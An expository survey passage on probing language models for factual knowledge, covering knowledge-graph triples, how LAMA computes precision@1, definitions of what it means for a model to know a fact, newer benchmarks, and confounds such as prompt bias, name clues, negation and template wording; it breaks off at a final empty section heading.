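# Precision@1 on separate facts and structured metrics of what language models know

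## Facts as triples, and what it means to know one

A language model learns many facts about the world while being trained to predict words in text. To measure how many, researchers usually take facts from a database, turn each one into a sentence with a gap, and count how often the model's first choice for the gap is the listed answer. This score, called precision@1, treats each fact separately. Structured metrics score groups of related questions together, because facts bear on one another in ways that separate questions can't detect. Both approaches write facts in the same form, and both rely on a view, usually unstated, of what it would mean for a model to know a fact.

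### Triples and relations

The database is a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The entities (people, places, things) are the points of the graph, and each triple is a labelled link from one point to another. The usual source is Wikidata, the public database that volunteers build alongside Wikipedia. Some authors call a knowledge graph a "knowledge base", and *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a review of the field by Safavi and Koutra (2021), treats the two terms as interchangeable.

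Here is a very small knowledge graph about an invented family:

- (Nora, sibling of, Emil)
- (Ruth, parent of, Nora)
- (Nora, born in, Graz)
- (Graz, located in, Austria)

Anyone who reads the four triples can also infer that Emil is a sibling of Nora, that Nora is a child of Ruth, and that Nora was born in Austria. The list contains none of these facts, but they follow from what the relations mean. *RotatE* (2019), a paper on predicting missing links in knowledge graphs, defines three relation patterns that allow such inferences: symmetry, inversion and composition. A transitive relation is the special case of composition in which a relation composes with itself.

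| Pattern | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | if (x, r, y), then (y, r, x) | Nora is a sibling of Emil, so Emil is a sibling of Nora |
| Inverse | if (x, r, y), then (y, s, x) | Ruth is a parent of Nora, so Nora is a child of Ruth |
| Composed | if (x, r, y) and (y, s, z), then (x, t, z) | Nora was born in Graz and Graz is in Austria, so Nora was born in Austria |
| Transitive | if (x, r, y) and (y, r, z), then (x, r, z) | Graz is in Styria and Styria is in Austria, so Graz is in Austria |

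A set of triples can seem to imply facts that it doesn't. Ruth is Nora's parent and Emil is Nora's sibling, but Ruth may not be Emil's parent, since Nora and Emil could be half-siblings. "Parent of" also isn't transitive, since Ruth's mother is Nora's grandmother, not her parent.

Relations also differ in how many right answers they allow. "Born in" is N-1 (many-to-one) because many people can share a birthplace, but each person has only one. This holds only if all the answers are places of the same kind. If cities and countries both count, "Graz" and "Austria" are both correct for Nora. "Sibling of" is N-M (many-to-many) because Nora may have several siblings, and each of them may have several too. The relation between a country and its capital is 1-1 (one-to-one).

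Whether a wrong answer contradicts the graph depends on how many right answers the question can have. A person has only one city of birth, so if the graph records Graz as Nora's and a model answers Linz, the model contradicts the graph. If the model names Paul as Nora's sibling, that may be false, but it doesn't contradict anything in the graph, because Nora could have two brothers.

### How a model fills a blank

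To put a triple to a model, a researcher writes a template for the relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", inserts the subject and leaves the object blank: "Nora was born in ___". This is a cloze prompt, a format that Safavi and Koutra trace to work by Taylor in 1953. The model, with its parameters frozen, then ranks the candidate words for the blank by probability. (Nora is invented, so no model has anything to recall about her. A real test uses people whom the training text is likely to mention.)

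How the ranking comes about depends on the type of model. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is a masked model. In training, the procedure hides words at random positions in a text and BERT learns to restore them from the words on both sides. A cloze prompt is therefore almost exactly the task that BERT trained on. The tester puts a special marker where the object should go, and the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary at that position:

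$$p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \ldots, w_N)$$

GPT models, and nearly all of today's chat systems, work from left to right. They predict each word from the words before it:

$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

For "Nora was born in ___" this makes little difference, since the blank comes last and the model just continues the sentence. It matters a lot when the blank comes earlier. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the prompt "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", where the answer is "midfielder". BERT can use the word "position", but a left-to-right model has to choose after "Patrick Oboya plays in", when a city or a league would also be a sensible continuation.

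A second difficulty affects masked models more. Models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each blank holds one token. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, give the example of Togo, which one version of BERT splits into two tokens and another keeps whole. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, splits 88% of the names of the 194 UN member countries they checked. A test with one-token blanks would have to drop the countries with split names as answers.

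Wiland and colleagues get round both problems by doing without the blank. They take a list of candidate answers, write out the full sentence for each, and check which sentence the model finds most probable. In their illustration "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" has a log-likelihood of -6.2, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan at -7.1, Thimphu at -8.4 and Buenos Aires at -9.8, so the model's answer is Kampala. For a left-to-right model the log-likelihood of a sentence is just the sum over its tokens:

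$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Strictly speaking, a masked model has no such quantity, but the tester can compute a workable substitute. The tester hides the tokens one at a time, records the probability the model assigns to each hidden token given the rest, and adds up the logarithms. When a word has several tokens, the tester also hides those that come after the one being scored. Otherwise the model could use the end of a long name to predict its beginning, and long names would score too high.

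Choosing from a short list is easier for the model than choosing from its whole vocabulary, but it allows old and new models to be compared on the same test. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses the method to compare BERT and its recent successor ModernBERT with left-to-right models such as Llama and Qwen3.5, on 7,731 facts from 60 relations.

Some of the newest work still uses triples but no longer uses the cloze prompt. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask a model to state everything it can about an entity as triples, then check a sample of these against Wikipedia and web documents. They ran this on 20 models in September and October 2026. Their method has no fixed list of questions, but they still count individual triples.

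### Two ideas of knowing

For their benchmark, LAMA, Petroni and colleagues say that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. By this working definition, a model that completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" knows where Dante was born.

Anyone can apply this definition, because it needs no theory of what goes on inside the model and one question gives one verdict. It is also quite undemanding. Petroni and colleagues point out that BERT may succeed by associating words that often occur together, without anything one would want to call understanding. The definition can be too harsh as well, since a model may fail on one sentence and succeed on a paraphrase, which is what rewording tests examine. It also treats each fact separately. Suppose a model places Nora's birth in Graz and Graz in Austria, but completes "The country where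 Nora was born is ___" with "Germany". By this definition, the model knows two facts and lacks a third. The definition doesn't take into account that the three answers can't all be true.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that they can apply to a language model. Two of the five matter most for structured metrics.

The strict one says that knowledge is true belief, with a demanding notion of belief. A model knows a fact p if:

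1. p is true;
2. the model believes p;
3. the model believes everything that follows from p;
4. the model believes nothing that contradicts p.

The model that answered "Germany" now does worse. It completes both sentences correctly, and its two answers together imply "Austria", though neither does on its own. So the model doesn't know the two facts taken together.

A model could meet one of Conditions 3 and 4 and fail the other. Someone who has never wondered which country Graz is in fails to believe a consequence without believing anything false. A cloze test has trouble telling a missing belief from a false one, because a ranking always has a top entry. Unless the tester sets a minimum probability or lets the model decline, a model that hasn't learned the country still produces one, and for an N-1 relation that answer looks just like a contradiction.

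The second definition relaxes the first in two ways. It counts only the relevant consequences, and it requires them to hold with high probability instead of without exception. Fierro and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95. If Nora was born in Graz, it follows that she was born in Austria, which is plainly relevant. It also follows logically that Nora was born in Graz or Emil is an astronaut, but nobody would fault a model for getting that wrong.

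Fierro and colleagues apply both definitions to Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, using an example about the platypus. The model fails the strict definition and passes the weaker one. Under the strict definition, a model doesn't know a fact if it rejects even one of its consequences. The weaker definition allows such a rejection if the consequence is irrelevant or if the model's answers still meet the threshold. Whether Llama-3-8B knows this fact about the platypus therefore depends on what else a model must accept to count as knowing it. The example illustrates the definitions and doesn't measure how often models pass one and fail the other.

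They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. The questionnaire did not explain the requirement to believe what follows from a belief, so its results are poor evidence for or against condition 3.

### Is the strict definition too strict?

Philosophers have argued for decades about something close to condition 3, under the name of epistemic closure. In its simplest version, if you know P, and P implies Q, then you know Q. This is appealing because Q must be true if P is, but Alspector-Kelly notes in *Epistemic Closure* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that you may not realize P implies Q. Alspector-Kelly therefore works with a more careful version, in which you know Q if you know P and believe Q because P implies it.

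The careful version is much weaker than condition 3. It applies only to consequences that a person has already drawn and doesn't require anyone to draw them, so a model that never connects Graz with Austria would not be a counterexample.

Condition 3 is closer to logical omniscience, an unwelcome feature of standard formal models of knowledge, in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry quotes Jaakko Hintikka, who founded much of the subject, as granting in 1962 that a person "may fail to see that p entails q". Someone can know the axioms of a mathematical theory and be unable to state its distant theorems. Taken literally, condition 3 would rule out knowledge in people as well as in models, so it works better as an ideal than as a requirement. Condition 4 seems easier to defend, though people also hold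 contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The one-sentence definition is still inadequate. Even the weaker definition from Fierro and colleagues requires more than a single answer, as do other recent proposals. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Herrmann and Levinstein, who argue that attributing a belief to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not on one verbal report. There is no agreed definition yet, as Giordano and Razniewski acknowledge, and they limit themselves to describing what models output. Safavi and Koutra complained in 2021 that each study set its own standard for what a model should "know", and that the studies reached different conclusions as a result.

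### Why every test is a sample

Even someone who accepts the strict definition can't test it in full, because every fact has infinitely many consequences. For example, "Nora was born in Graz" implies "Nora was born in Graz or Q" for any statement Q.

Even without such artificial cases, one fact can imply many others. If a person has only one city of birth, then "Nora was born in Graz" implies that Nora was not born in Linz or any other city. Combined with the fact that Graz is in Austria, it also implies that she was not born in any other country. Each of these statements has paraphrases, and each can be combined with other facts to imply more.

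Fierro and colleagues accept that any test of their definition can only sample a fact's consequences. One clear failure shows that a model doesn't meet the strict definition, provided the tester has read the answer correctly, but a hundred passes show only that the model met it on those hundred questions. The weaker definition is more practical because a sample can estimate how often a model gets the relevant consequences right. But testers still have to decide which consequences are relevant, and two who decide differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model and fact.

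## How precision@1 is computed

LAMA avoids the problem of choosing consequences because it doesn't test any. Each item is a single fact, scored independently of the others. Petroni and colleagues published the benchmark in 2019 to compare six language models, the largest of which, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same kind of score, precision@1 (P@1).

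### From a triple to a mark

LAMA's facts come from four sources. Google-RE contains facts extracted from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. T-REx is a much larger set of Wikidata triples, from which LAMA takes 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. ConceptNet covers common-sense facts, such as "birds have feathers". Petroni and colleagues also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as sentences with a blank. Most follow-up work used only the T-REx part, as Kalo and Fichtel noted in *KAMEL* (2022).

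For a T-REx fact, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a triple, such as (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris).
2. Put the subject and object into the template for the relation, which gives "Adolphe Adam died in Paris". Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand.
3. Mask the object, which leaves "Adolphe Adam died in ___".
4. Have the model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens by their probability in the blank. These are the tokens that the vocabularies of all six models have in common.
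5. Delete from the ranking any other object that the data give as correct for the same subject and relation.
6. Mark the fact 1 if the listed object is now in first place, and 0 if it isn't.

Step 5 matters when a question has several right answers. BERT-large's first choice for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" is "India" and its second is "Uganda", which is the listed answer. If the data also link Kenya to India, the tester deletes "India", and "Uganda" moves up to first place. Otherwise "India" counts as an error even though it is true. Wiland and colleagues see this as a fault in all of LAMA's N-M relations. Their example is "Germany shares a border with ___", where the listed answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" counts as wrong. If testers follow step 5 as Petroni and colleagues describe it, true answers should count as wrong only where the data are incomplete.

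Let rank(o) be the position of the listed object after step 5. The mark for one fact is then

$$\text{P@}k(s,r,o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{rank}(o) \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and P@1 is the case where k = 1. Here are four of BERT-large's actual answers, with the log-probability of each candidate in brackets:

| Prompt | Top three candidates | Listed answer | P@1 | P@5 |
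| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Paris (-0.5), London (-3.5), Vienna (-3.6) | Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ | Rome (-1.8), Florence (-1.8), Naples (-1.9) | Florence | 0 | 1 |
| English bulldog is a subclass of ___ | dogs (-0.3), breeds (-2.2), dog (-2.4) | dog | 0 | 1 |
| Dani Alves plays with ___ | Santos (-2.4), Porto (-2.5), Sporting (-3.1) | Barcelona | 0 | 0 |

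The score depends only on the order of the candidates, not on the gaps between their probabilities. Paris is far ahead of London, at roughly 61% to 3% if the logarithms are natural. Rome and Florence are tied to one decimal place, but Rome ranks first and is wrong, so the model scores zero. The bulldog item is marked wrong because of a plural. For Dani Alves, the correct answer, "Barcelona", isn't among the top five.

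The benchmark score is an average of averages. The tester first averages the marks within each relation and then averages the results across relations:

$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|F_r|} \sum_{(s,r,o) \in F_r} \text{P@}k(s,r,o)$$

Here R is the set of relations and F_r is the set of facts for relation r. On Google-RE, BERT-large scored 16.1% on 2,937 places of birth, 1.4% on 1,825 dates of birth and 14.0% on 765 places of death. The mean of the three is 10.5%, which is the published score. Pooling all 5,527 facts would have given 11.0%. Under the rule that Petroni and colleagues chose, one place of death carries almost four times the weight of one place of birth, because its relation has fewer facts. (The SQuAD questions aren't sorted into relations, so their score is a plain average.)

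### What the models scored in 2019

BERT-large did best on all four sources. Its P@1, in percent, appears below next to a simple baseline.

| Source | Facts | Relations | Frequency baseline | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, 1-1 | 937 | 2 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, N-1 | 20,006 | 23 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
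| T-REx, N-M | 13,096 | 16 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | n/a | n/a | 17.4 |

For each relation, the frequency baseline ranks objects by how often they are the answer in the test data, and it uses that ranking for every subject. No real model could do this, since it requires seeing the answers first. The baseline's score is the highest a model could get by giving the same answer for every subject of a relation.

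On T-REx that is quite a lot, because some relations have one dominant answer. Wiland and colleagues found that the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time in the relation between places and continents. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) states that this kind of test assumes one can't predict a fact from other facts of the same relation. The baseline predicts facts in that way, and it beat all four of the models that weren't versions of BERT. The best of those, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%.

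BERT-large's lead over the baseline varies a lot with the type of relation. In 1-1 relations such as "capital of", answers hardly repeat, so the baseline gets almost nothing right and BERT-large's 74.5% is strong evidence that it uses the subject. In N-M relations, its lead is only about two points. The score alone can't rule out that BERT-large was guessing there, but it doesn't prove it either, since BERT-large may have got different facts right than the baseline did.

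Counting lower-ranked answers as well as the top one raises the scores considerably. On T-REx, BERT had the right object among its top ten candidates about 60% of the time and among its top 100 about 80%. Petroni and colleagues reported these figures because another system built on top of the model could still use a right answer that wasn't ranked first.

The paper also compares BERT-large with conventional software. One system, which extracted triples from sentences, was given sentences known to state the test facts. It also got credit for finding the right object even when it attached that object to the wrong subject. It scored 33.8% on T-REx, slightly above BERT-large, and 7.6% on Google-RE, slightly below. On the SQuAD questions, a question-answering system called DrQA scored 37.5%, well ahead of BERT-large. The gap was smaller when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted, with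 DrQA at 63.5% and BERT-large at 57.1%. BERT-large had no special training for any of these tasks and couldn't look anything up.

### Why the test has this form

Petroni and colleagues use single-token answers because generating longer ones involves many extra settings that would affect the score, such as how to compare a short answer with a long one. They use a shared vocabulary for all six models because a model with more words to choose from has a harder task. ELMo's own vocabulary had about 800,000 tokens and BERT's about 30,000.

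The test masks only the object. To ask about the subject, a tester can use the inverse relation, such as "contained by" in place of "contains". A masked relation would be harder to score because most relations take several words to express and can be worded in many ways.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" defends using a single template by comparing a model to a database. A database has one name for each relation, and if the name is "works-for", a user who types "is-working-for" gets no answer. Researchers measure a database's accuracy using the correct name, so the paper argues that one fixed wording is acceptable for a model too. The analogy is imperfect, because a user can look up the names of a database's relations but can't look up which wording suits a model.

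For some relations, Petroni and colleagues found templates that worked better than the one they used, and others that worked worse. They accept that wording matters and conclude that the score is a lower bound on what a model knows. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of an unclear prompt, "Obama is a ___ by profession". A model that fails on it might do better with "Obama worked as a ___".

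This argument relies on their definition of knowing. If a model knows every fact whose blank it can fill correctly, each mark of 1 represents a known fact, and trying more templates can only add to the total. If some right answers are lucky guesses, the score could also be too high.

Searching for better prompts doesn't solve the problem either. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023), a survey of such tests, reports that some automatically optimized prompts retrieve facts even from models with random parameters. These models have learned nothing, so the prompts themselves must carry information about the answers.

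### Why the metric spread

The survey lists 33 methods of testing models for facts, and 24 of them use P@1 or P@k. Youssef and colleagues collected papers that cite the LAMA paper, so the count shows that the metric was standard among those papers but is weaker evidence about the whole field.

Precision@1 is easy to compute because Wikidata already has the facts, the model needs no further training, and a masked model can answer a prompt in a single pass. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the program only checks whether the model's top-ranked token is identical to the correct one. Every model ranks the same candidates for the same prompts and receives a single overall score, so it is simple to compare a new model with an old one.

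That comparison becomes harder as the list of models grows, because each new vocabulary can shrink the shared one. For RoBERTa, Wiland and colleagues calculated that a tester would have to discard an average of 63% of LAMA's T-REx facts per relation because of split answers, and all the facts in the musical instruments relation. The fill-in-the-blank format can also underestimate what left-to-right models recall, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes.

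### What testers use now

Researchers usually test today's large models with short questions and have another model grade the replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions that each have a single, stable answer. A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. It grades by meaning, so it would probably accept "dogs" for "dog". When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the grader on two.

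The basic SimpleQA score is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, which is P@1 in all but name. What's new is that the model can decline to answer. Wei and colleagues therefore also report the share correct among the questions attempted, and combine the two shares, a and b, into an F-score:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

In their results, GPT-4o hardly ever declined to answer. It answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and had an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly but declined 35% of them, so it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, and its F-score was 35.0.

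AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 harder questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers. When they launched the test in November 2025, the highest accuracy of any model was 39%. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, and on the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a main score of 67. Those two figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%.

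Researchers who study smaller, open models more often rank whole statements, the method Wiland and colleagues introduced with BEAR. They report only P@1, averaged over all facts instead of over relations. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and compared them using BEAR. The scores ranged from 28.0% to 34.4%.

When a model chooses from a list of answers, its precision@1 depends on which wrong answers are in the list. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) gave a model five candidates for each of 500 facts in English. It chose correctly 68.8% of the time when they drew the wrong candidates at random, and 55.2% when they picked ones close to the right answer.

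Some tests no longer assume that each question has one right answer. *REAP* (2026) describes a series of challenges in which the model must give the full set of objects for a subject and relation, and the set may be empty. But Giordano and Razniewski still describe fixed questions with reference answers as the dominant way to test what models know, and these tests nearly always score each question separately.

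Improving a question set can even mean removing related questions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly by removing near-duplicates like these and by allowing only one question per source page. This keeps a single topic from dominating the average, but it leaves few questions whose answers bear on one another.

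Oji and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also count how often a model gets the same fact right in two languages. With the closely related wrong answers, one of their models scored 52.6% in English and 46.6% in Persian, and it got 31.4% of the facts right in both languages. Based on the two separate scores alone, the share it got right in both could have been anywhere from 0% to 46.6%.

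## What one right or wrong answer shows

A count of the facts a model gets right, in one language or two, is only as reliable as the marking of each answer. A model can give the listed answer without having learned the fact, or get no mark for a fact it has learned. Most of the evidence on these two errors comes from tests of BERT and other models of its generation, so the scores are out of date, but the errors can arise in any test that judges a model by one answer per fact.

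### Guesses that come with the prompt

Some answers fit a prompt better than others, whoever the subject is. "Was born in ___" suggests a large city even if you don't know who was born. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured this prompt bias in BERT-large by hiding the subject as well as the object, so that "Steve Jobs was born in ___" became "___ was born in ___". The model's probabilities for the second blank could then depend only on the remaining words. For each relation, the paper compared these probabilities with the answers BERT-large gave when the prompts included the subjects. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. This held for LAMA's hand-written prompts and for two sets that other researchers had produced automatically.

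A correlation like this could appear even if the model knew the facts. If most of the people in a test were born in Paris, a model that knew every birthplace would answer "Paris" most of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on WIKI-UNI, a new set of Wikidata facts. It has the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA, but within a relation every answer occurs equally often. On average, a relation's five most common correct answers cover 48% of its questions in LAMA and only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's answers stayed almost as concentrated, with its five most frequent answers covering 58% of the questions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

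BERT-large gave one of its five most common answers on 52% of WIKI-UNI's questions. No five answers are correct for more than 8% of the questions, so on at least 44% BERT-large gave one of these answers and was marked wrong.

Giving the same answer for every subject of a relation would score at most 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large scored almost ten times as much, so it must have made some use of the subjects. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that earlier scores measured how well the prompts fitted LAMA's answers, and not how well the model retrieved facts. Part of the fall in BERT-large's score may also come from harder facts, since a set that contains every answer equally often gives more weight to obscure answers. But if the model would have given the same answer for almost any subject, getting it right is poor evidence that it knows the fact.

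The bias probably starts with word frequencies in the training text. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimates how such frequencies affect the predictions of 32 models. The answers of BERT-like models depended to some degree on how often the object occurs with the wording of the prompt and with the subject. The dependence on the subject is harder to call a fault, because a model trained on text where "Dante" often appears near "Florence" may get his birthplace right as a result. The same association may also lead it to answer "Florence" when asked where he died, although he died in Ravenna.

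### Clues in the subject's name

A model can also use the subject without knowing the fact, if the name gives the answer away. BERT-base correctly completes "The native language of Jean Marais is ___" with "French". But it answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, and "Albanian" for the French actress Orane Demazis. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compare this to a quiz contestant who gets the first question right and the second wrong. The contestant scores 50%, but the second answer makes you doubt that they knew the first.

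To find out how much such guessing adds to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues deleted facts in two steps:

1. They removed every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This took out 12% of all facts, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For facts about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they asked BERT about each part of the name separately, with prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the answer to the original question was among BERT's top three for any part of the name, they removed the fact. This took out 58% of the facts about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

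The facts that remain after both steps make up LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names". The table gives P@1, in percent, on Google-RE and T-REx together.

| Model | All facts | After step 1 | After both steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base with names replaced | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The last row is a useful control. Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a vector, a list of numbers representing the person or thing, which a separate program had learned from Wikipedia. This hid the name's spelling from the model, and the score hardly changed. If the remaining facts were simply harder, this version should have scored lower on them too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the vectors contain information from Wikipedia that plain BERT may lack.

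On Google-RE, whose questions are mostly about places of birth and death, names mattered even more. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score there fell from 11.4% to 5.7%, and RoBERTa's from 5.3% to 2.2%. Adding knowledge to a model during training doesn't remove the problem. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* reports that one such model, DKPLM, drops from 32.0% to 22.9% on T-REx.

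The filter deletes the fact that Jean Marais spoke French even though BERT-large may well have known it, so 23.0% is not the corrected share of LAMA's facts that the model knows. Poerner and colleagues claim only that a right answer about someone with a typically French name is insufficient evidence of knowledge. The second step also relies on BERT's associations with names, so the remaining facts may still contain clues that a different model could use.

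### Negated and misleading prompts

BERT-large completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and is slightly more confident in the second answer. Someone who knows that birds can fly wouldn't give that answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar negation into LAMA's templates by hand and counted how often a model's top answer stayed the same. BERT-large's stayed the same on 45% of N-1 facts from T-REx, 54% of N-M facts and 23% of 1-1 facts. One version of ELMo, an older model, gave the same answer on 89% of the N-1 facts.

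BERT-large completes both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of ___" and "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___" with "Paris". This is a problem for Petroni and colleagues' definition of knowing, because if the first answer counts as knowing that Oopa died in Paris, the second should count as believing that he didn't. The second answer doesn't prove that the model has failed to store where Oopa died. Some negated prompts do get sensible answers, such as "Lexus is not owned by ___", for which the first choice is "Ferrari".

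Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that forcing the model to answer makes the results look worse. They found that probabilities were generally somewhat lower for negated prompts, but no probability cut-off separated the good answers to ordinary prompts from the bad answers to negated ones.

Researchers suspected that BERT handles negation badly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, so they trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of negated and non-negated sentences. The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites, and it followed the strict rule that if "x is good" is true, so is "x is not bad". The model reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% right among those it had to infer. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right, so it was able to learn the rule, but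 the fill-in-the-blank training hadn't taught it. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the model failed even when negated sentences were common.

A negated prompt is hard to score because it has many right answers. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) measures wrong answers instead. It takes the model's top k candidates and computes what share of their combined probability belongs to words on a list of known errors, so a lower score is better. For "Birds cannot ___", BERT-large's top three candidates are "fly" (-0.3), "sing" (-3.6) and "speak" (-4.1), with log-probabilities in brackets. If "fly" is the only word on the list, the score is about 94%. "Birds cannot sing" is also false, but "sing" counts against the model only if it is on the list.

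Kassner and Schütze also tested how easily a single word could change a correct answer. They took only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call this mispriming, after psychology experiments in which a first word influences a person's response to a second. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers lost among 7,034 N-1 facts from T-REx and 386 places of birth. Each example in the table goes before "Munich is located in ___".

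| Inserted material | Example | N-1 facts | Places of birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The answer to another question about the same relation | Somalia? | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that the model already ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." … | 41.2 | 98.4 |

The third row is the hardest test because Kassner and Schütze picked the word most likely to mislead the model. A person who knew where someone was born would still ignore it. BERT-large missed nearly every birthplace it had previously got right, which suggests that the right answer had only a weak lead over the alternatives, and P@1 doesn't measure the size of that lead.

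Later researchers have tried to sort right answers by how the model reached them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) counts an answer as exact recall only if it is correct, stays among the top three candidates for at least five rewordings, shows no sign of a known bias, and concerns a fact the model has memorized. These checks select clear cases for studying how models retrieve facts. They aren't meant to estimate how many facts a model knows, because an answer that fails one could still come from knowledge.

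### One unlucky template

BERT completes "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but it correctly completes "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may have learned a fact from sentences quite unlike the tester's template. They searched for better templates automatically and released the results as LPAQA, an archive of prompts.

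They had two ways to find prompts. The first was to collect Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keep the words that connect them. The second was to translate an existing prompt into German and back. For each relation, they used a separate set of facts to find out which prompts worked best, and then tested them on LAMA's T-REx facts. These are the best scores they reached with each way of using the prompts, in percent:

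| Prompts | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA's own template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| One selected prompt per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| A weighted combination of prompts | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct under at least one prompt | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points, and replacing "was created in" with "was made in" raised it by 11 points on another. Petroni and colleagues had found BERT-large less sensitive to wording than the other models they tested, so a bad template may have lowered the other models' accuracy even more.

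Cao and colleagues dispute that the whole gain is knowledge LAMA had missed, and some of the winning prompts support them. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, LAMA's "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while the mined prompt "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. For citizenship, "[X] returned to [Y]" raised the score from zero to 43.6%. These two prompts express different relations from the ones being tested. They score well because the answers models tend to give to them, even with the subject hidden, are close to the answers that are common in LAMA.

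Jiang and colleagues also report a measure that helps separate the two explanations. They computed accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that a common answer such as "French" counts no more than a rare one. By this measure, the best combination of prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 22.8% to 26.6% and BERT-large's from 25.7% to 30.7%. These gains are less than half as large as before, but better prompts still seem to have retrieved some additional facts as well as improving the guesses.

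The same caution applies to the last row of the table. Counting a fact as known if any prompt produces the right answer gives the model dozens of attempts, and prompts with different biases will produce different lucky guesses. According to *KAMEL*, even models with random parameters have reached 21% on LAMA after tuning on a separate set of facts.

### Right answers that the test rejects or never asks for

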